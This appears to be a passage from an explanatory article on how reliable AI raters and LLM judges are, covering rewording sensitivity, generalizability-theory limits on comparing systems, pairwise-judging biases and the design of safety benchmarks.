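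A correction may stop working when conditions change. When Lin applied the average offsets from the first interviews to the new ones, the median share flagged fell from 51% to 23%, although 34% of the participants in the new interviews had reached the questionnaire's threshold. Thresholds set to match the share flagged carried over better and gave 37%. A new version of the model can also undo a correction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) tested five version changes in AI essay graders, and all five shifted the average score, by up to 133 points on a 1,000-point scale. Scoring the same 20 essays with the old and new versions was usually enough to detect four of the five shifts.

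### Sending disagreements to people

A team could let the AI raters decide the cases they agree on and have people review the others. Lin simulated this with the recalibrated raters, referring a participant to human reviewers whenever fewer than 80% of the raters agreed. The majority of raters was right about 86% of the remaining participants, compared with 78% of all participants.

Much of the gain came from removing hard cases. Of the 45 positives in an average test set, the rule deferred 21 to reviewers and kept 24, and the majority vote caught only 56% of those it kept. If the reviewers judged every deferred case correctly, the combined system would catch about 34 of the 45, compared with 26 for the majority vote alone. The other 10 or 11 would get no review, because the AI raters had agreed that they were not depressed.

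### Agreement across rewordings

Lin correlated each rater's scores with those of the same model under the other four wordings, a check that avoids the effort of collecting labels. Unlike Cronbach's alpha, this agreement tracked accuracy well, with a correlation of 0.71 across raters and a median of 0.67 within models.

Lin then tested a rule that chose, for each model, the configuration with the most agreement across wordings. In the new interviews, the chosen configuration beat the model's median configuration for nine of 11 models, but mostly because the rule avoided configurations that used letters as answers. Lin also compared the rule with one fixed, sensible setup: the questionnaire's own wording, digits, the participant's speech and weighted averages. The rule did better for only five models and was slightly worse on average. Rewording can therefore expose a fragile setup, but here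 it didn't lead to a better one than an evaluator might have chosen at the start.

Lin's measure can also miss shifts in score that change who is flagged. It is a correlation, so a rewording that added four points to everyone's score would leave it at 1. Comparing verdicts directly avoids that problem but still misses repeated errors. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 AI judges two wordings of the same instruction and counted how often each judge's decisions matched. They point out that a judge that is wrong on every item in the same way under both wordings gets a perfect score.

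A judge's inconsistency on identical prompts also complicates the comparison. When Claude Haiku rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, it gave the same score 99.8% of the time if the instruction stayed the same and 79.2% if the wording changed, a drop of about 21 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped only about five points, from 67.0% to 61.6%, but this doesn't show that it was more robust, because its scores already changed a third of the time under the same instruction. Bellibatlu and colleagues therefore draw no conclusions about wording when a judge agrees with itself less than 90% of the time on an identical prompt.

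*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from paraphrasing the prompt. Fleiss's kappa was 0.89 when five models repeated the same prompt, but averaged 0.40 across five paraphrases. Unweighted kappa counts near misses as full disagreements, which helps explain the kappa of 0.28 on a ten-point scale. Yes-or-no questions have no near misses, yet kappa still averaged only 0.26 to 0.39 on those about dialogue, although a lopsided split between yes and no might have lowered these averages.

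Safety judges have the same weakness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that moving a safety policy's exceptions to a section at the front, with their content unchanged, reversed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the judge's usual inconsistency. GPT-5.4-mini changed 7 to 9% of its verdicts after such rewrites, but it also changed 6.8% when the policy stayed the same.

### Larger models and a better criterion

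Lin used small models because the license for the interviews required local processing. The models also had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Larger models ranked participants better, and their configurations agreed more, so today's best models might do considerably better than these 11.

They still have offsets, at least in other subjects. Lyu and Thompson compared 33 judge configurations with workers who had rated AI replies to tasks from their own occupations. The workers found 61.1% of the replies acceptable, while the judges accepted between 3.0% and 97.9%. Claude Opus 4.7 accepted the fewest, but it was almost exactly as good at picking the better of two replies as a fine-tuned judge that accepted about 90%. Sunkavalli's 12 essay graders, which included several Claude models, all correlated with human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores for the same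 essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000.

In Sunkavalli's study, the essays explained far more of the variance (57%) than the graders' strictness did (17%). Lin's ratio of nearly three to one in favor of the model is therefore probably specific to small models and a difficult task. But differences in strictness of this size are enough to change decisions. At a cut-off of 600, 56% of all essays had passing human scores but failing scores from one of the cheaper graders. After calibration on 100 essays with human scores, that grader still misclassified 26% of essays, now with more wrong passes than wrong failures.

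The questionnaire is also an imperfect criterion. It records participants' own reports from before the interview, not a clinician's diagnosis. Participants may not have mentioned some of their symptoms to the interviewer, so part of the raters' apparent error could be due to information missing from the transcript. The raters' scores also tracked post-traumatic stress symptoms about as closely as depression. The questionnaires for the two conditions correlated at 0.84 in this group, so Lin couldn't tell whether the raters had measured depression or distress in general.

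None of this affects the 40% disagreement between raters, which doesn't depend on which raters were right. But no clinicians rated the transcripts, so it is unknown whether they would have agreed better than the AI raters did.

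## Comparing AI systems with one judge: the limit on reliability

In Lin's study, the number of people a rater flagged depended largely on how strict it was. If an evaluator only wants to know which of two AI systems is safer, and the same judge scores both on the same prompts, the judge's strictness and the difficulty of the prompts mostly cancel out. But if the judge prefers one system, perhaps because of its writing style, that preference would still bias the comparison.

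Here, the object of measurement in generalizability theory is the AI system instead of the reply. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, estimated the variance components for this case from about 350,000 judgments. The 42 systems were 14 models with three prompt configurations each. Nine AI judges scored every answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three general chatbot benchmarks (MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2) and a fourth set that Anand built. None of these is a safety benchmark, so the study shows how the limit on reliability works but not how high it is for safety scores.

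### Why more items stop helping

Suppose n judges score every system's answers to N items, r times each. The error variance of a system's average score, for the purpose of comparing systems, is

error = (system × item) / N + (system × judge) / n + (system × item × judge) / (N × n) + residual / (N × n × r)

and the reliability of the comparison is system / (system + error), where each name stands for a variance component. With one judge, n is 1. As N grows, every term that contains N shrinks toward zero, and only the system × judge term remains. The reliability therefore can't exceed

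ceiling = system / (system + system × judge)

A judge that likes one system's style will like it on new items too, so extra items only measure that preference more precisely.

On the MT-Bench questions, the system variance was 0.044 and the ceiling was 0.600, so the system × judge variance was about 0.029. The table gives the reliability of several single-run designs, calculated from Anand's variance components.

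| Judges | Items | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 0.46 |
| 1 | 300 | 0.58 |
| 1 | Unlimited | 0.60 |
| 2 | 30 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.81 |
| Unlimited | 30 | 0.82 |

Adding a second judge improves reliability about as much as using ten times as many items. Anand concludes that the gains from adding items level off and the gains from adding judges don't, but the last row shows that the gains from adding judges also level off if the number of items is fixed. A system may happen to do well on those 30 questions, and no number of judges can correct for that. Anand's estimate that MT-Bench needs 25 judges for a reliability of 0.80 is so high because it assumes 30 items. With the benchmark's full 80 items, about five judges would be enough.

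### The choice of judges and systems

| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Smallest detectable difference, nine judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 0.63 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 0.58 |
| Anand's screened set | 0.746 | 0.929 | 1.24 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 0.71 |

Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a duplicate of another judge accessed through a different provider. A judge that ranks the systems differently from the others increases the system × judge variance. On MT-Bench, this variance was 67% of the system variance with all nine judges and 25% with the six current ones.

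Anand treats the six as the main result, which makes sense for an evaluator who considers only current models. Anand writes that even with these models, a single judge can't reach 0.80 on MT-Bench, however many items it scores. That is too definite, because the estimated ceiling of 0.798 has a 95% interval from 0.68 to 0.87.

All these ceilings depend on treating the judge as a random facet. If an evaluator treats one judge as fixed, they no longer apply, but the result then shows only which system that judge prefers.

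The ceiling also depends on what counts as a system. When Anand compared the 14 models instead of the 42 combinations of model and prompt configuration, the MT-Bench ceiling fell from 0.600 to 0.404. The scoring instructions also affect the ceiling. MT-Bench's own template, which has a ten-point scale and reference answers for some questions, raised it from 0.623 to 0.798 on matched material without extra calls to the judge.

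### The smallest detectable difference

Developers usually want to know whether a particular gap between two systems is real. Anand calculates

smallest detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × error)

The formula doubles the error variance because both systems' averages contain error. If two systems are equally good, their averages will differ by more than the smallest detectable difference only 5% of the time. On MT-Bench with one judge and 30 items, the error variance is about 0.051, so the smallest detectable difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 0.051) = 0.63 points on the five-point range. Unlimited items would reduce it only to about 0.47 points.

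The name is somewhat misleading, because if the true difference is exactly 0.63 points, the measured difference will exceed 0.63 only about half the time. The true difference must be about 0.90 points to have an 80% chance of being detected.

In points, the smallest detectable difference is largest for the screened set, at 1.24, but the systems in that set were also much further apart. Their averages covered a range of 2.63 points, compared with 1.09 on MT-Bench. Relative to the spread of the systems, the smallest detectable difference is 1.77 standard deviations for the screened set and 2.67 for MT-Bench.

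Anand also collected 17 improvements on MT-Bench reported in published papers. Their median was 0.17 points after conversion to the same scale, and all 17 were too small to detect by this standard. They may still be real for the judge each paper used, because Anand's figure measures whether another judge would probably agree. The judges behind that figure also include the weak and outdated ones.

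None of this applies to a fixed safety threshold, because the error formula leaves out the judge's strictness. *CyclicJudge* (2026) found that constant differences between judges accounted for more than 94% of the variance of MT-Bench scores in its default setup. A reliable ranking also doesn't show that the top system is safe enough. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) objects to relative grades for this reason, and adds that they penalize safe systems that rank low.

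### Asking which answer is better

Anand then tried pairwise comparison, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Four judges compared 12 systems with the same baseline model on 24 items, twice in each order. After Anand removed incomplete data, 11 systems and 19 items remained. The system variance was 0.0801 and the system × judge variance only 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986 (interval 0.934 to 1.000). Anand concludes that the low ceilings come from scoring answers one at a time, not from AI judging in general.

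Coarse scores may be part of the reason. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge gave only about 20 different scores, so 67% of answer pairs tied. When asked to compare the answers directly, the judge found differences that did not appear in its scores.

But Anand doesn't report a single-score ceiling for the same 11 systems, 19 items and four judges, so some of the improvement may come from the change of sample. Without the models from 2023, the pairwise ceiling was 0.954 to 0.974, and its interval went as low as 0.824. This lower bound is above the nine-judge single-score ceilings but below three of the four single-score ceilings with current judges, contrary to Anand's claim that it is above all of them.

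Small differences can also go undetected when the ceiling is near 1. The systems' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and errors look small beside such a wide range. But with a system × judge variance of 0.0011, one judge can't detect a difference in win rate smaller than about nine percentage points (1.96 × √0.0022 = 0.092), however many items it judges. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was seven points.

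Pairwise comparison also introduces an order effect. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and the advantage reached 25 points for one system. Evaluators can average over both orders, which requires twice as many judgments, but if they use only one order, they could mistake this advantage for an improvement.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, found much less agreement between judges, even when judges saw each pair in both orders. Five judges compared 4,000 pairs of replies that chatbot users had already voted on. The replies came from nine systems, all from 2025 and so probably closer in quality than Anand's. Han and Kim compared each judge's ranking of the systems with the users' ranking by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89.

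Users clearly preferred one system in 23 of the pairs. Two of the judges reliably picked that system in 22 of those 23 pairs after 25 verdicts per pair. GPT-6 Luna failed to pick it reliably in 16 pairs at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. Luna scored Anthropic's systems about 25 percentage points higher than users did, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored them 11 points lower. Adding more items can't average out preferences like these. Han and Kim had turned off Luna's reasoning, which may explain its poor result. Users' votes also measure which reply people liked, which may not be the correct one.

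Judges can also agree because they share a bias. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) rewrote a judge's less-preferred answer to sound more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but only 9% of the time when the judge scored the answers separately. If every judge favors assertive answers, reliability rises, so pairwise comparison could be more reliable but less accurate than separate scoring.

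### Screening items to separate systems

Choosing items that better separate the systems can raise the ceiling, although adding more items can't. To build the fourth set, Anand had five systems answer 71 candidate prompts and a judge from outside the panel score the answers. Anand kept the 38 prompts on which the systems' scores varied most and used 30 of them in the main study. System variance on these prompts was 0.456, about ten times as high as on MT-Bench. The system × judge variance was only about five times as high, so the ceiling rose.

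The gain didn't extend to comparisons among ten current frontier models, where differences between systems made up only 1.9% of the variance on the screened set, compared with 2.8% on MT-Bench. Prompts that separate strong systems from weak ones may not separate strong systems from each other.

Screening is riskier for safety benchmarks because it removes prompts that reveal rare harms. If a share p of systems gives a harmful reply to a prompt, the variance between systems on that prompt is p(1 − p). For 42 systems, this is 0.25 if half fail, 0.023 if one fails, and zero if all fail. A screen would therefore drop a prompt that elicits dangerous instructions from every system, and very likely one that elicits them from a single system. Neither prompt helps much to rank the systems, but a developer about to release one of the failing systems needs to know about both.

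Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) apply this kind of selection in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, picking the most informative prompts for each model as the test proceeds. On AIR-Bench 2024, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts in 314 risk categories, six prompts per model were enough for a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full results. That saves a great deal of money if only the ranking matters, but six prompts can cover at most six of the 314 categories. They also caution that safety may not be a single trait, since a model can refuse direct requests and still be vulnerable to prompt injection (instructions hidden in material it reads).

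Sampling from every type of risk doesn't fully solve the problem. In *MemRiskBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents, this approach preserved coverage but had a detection score of only 0.345 for high-risk models. It would be safer to rank systems on screened items and individually examine every failure on a separate set of severe harms.

### Cached responses

Anand's first estimate of the residual variance was zero because of a technical fault. The software that sent requests to the judges stored their responses and returned the stored copy whenever it received the same request again. As a result, 99.8% of the repeated scores were exact copies, and the judges appeared to be perfectly consistent. Anand discovered the fault because the study had logged an identifier for each response.

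Any test of a judge's stability can go wrong in this way. According to *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), major providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic did not return stored replies themselves at the time, so evaluators who suspect stored replies should first check the software between them and the provider. Evaluators should also check that repeated responses have different identifiers before they report near-perfect repeatability.

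### What a safety benchmark would need

To calculate a ceiling for a safety benchmark, evaluators would need several judges to apply the same rubric more than once to the same replies from many AI systems. Existing studies cover parts of this design.

*Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) tested 13 models on the prompts of five safety benchmarks and scored the responses to each benchmark's prompts with all five benchmarks' scoring methods. A model's unsafe rate varied more across scoring methods (median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points) than across prompt sets (9.9 points). The safest and least safe models mostly kept their ranks, but one model trained for finance varied by nine places. Each scoring method has its own judge, rubric and threshold, so the study can't show how much of this variation came from the judge.

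In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) kept one judge and varied its instructions. Across 12 wordings, the harmful-response rate on the HarmBench benchmark ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% for DeepSeek V3 but only from 3.2% to 5.2% for GPT-4.1. The wording changed both the overall rates and the gap between the systems. Applying Anand's formula to Zhang's published rates, with wordings in place of judges, gives a ceiling of about 0.85 for a single wording.

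The judge mattered much less in *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how embodied AI handles risk. Replacing the judge while keeping the reference answers and criteria fixed never changed a score by more than 1.5 percentage points. For the five systems and three judges on one of its two tracks, the limit on reliability is about 0.99, or 0.91 without the weakest system. Detailed criteria may therefore remove most of the problem, but the gap between these two figures shows how much one weak system can inflate a judge's apparent reliability.

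Five or six systems are too few for a precise estimate. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) tested six models on four safety benchmarks and found a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, with an interval from 0.000 to 0.879. A useful study would need dozens of systems, about as close in safety as the versions a developer compares before a release. It would also need enough violations, because Anand's factor of 1.96 assumes that averages roughly follow a normal distribution, which is a poor approximation when a system produces only two or three harmful replies.

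Such a study would also need human reference labels. On a set of article summaries that experts had rated, Anand increased reliability from 0.711 to 0.959 by adding judges and items, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.596 to 0.710. For a safety benchmark, people would have to label replies from every system to find out whether the judges miss more violations from some systems than from others.
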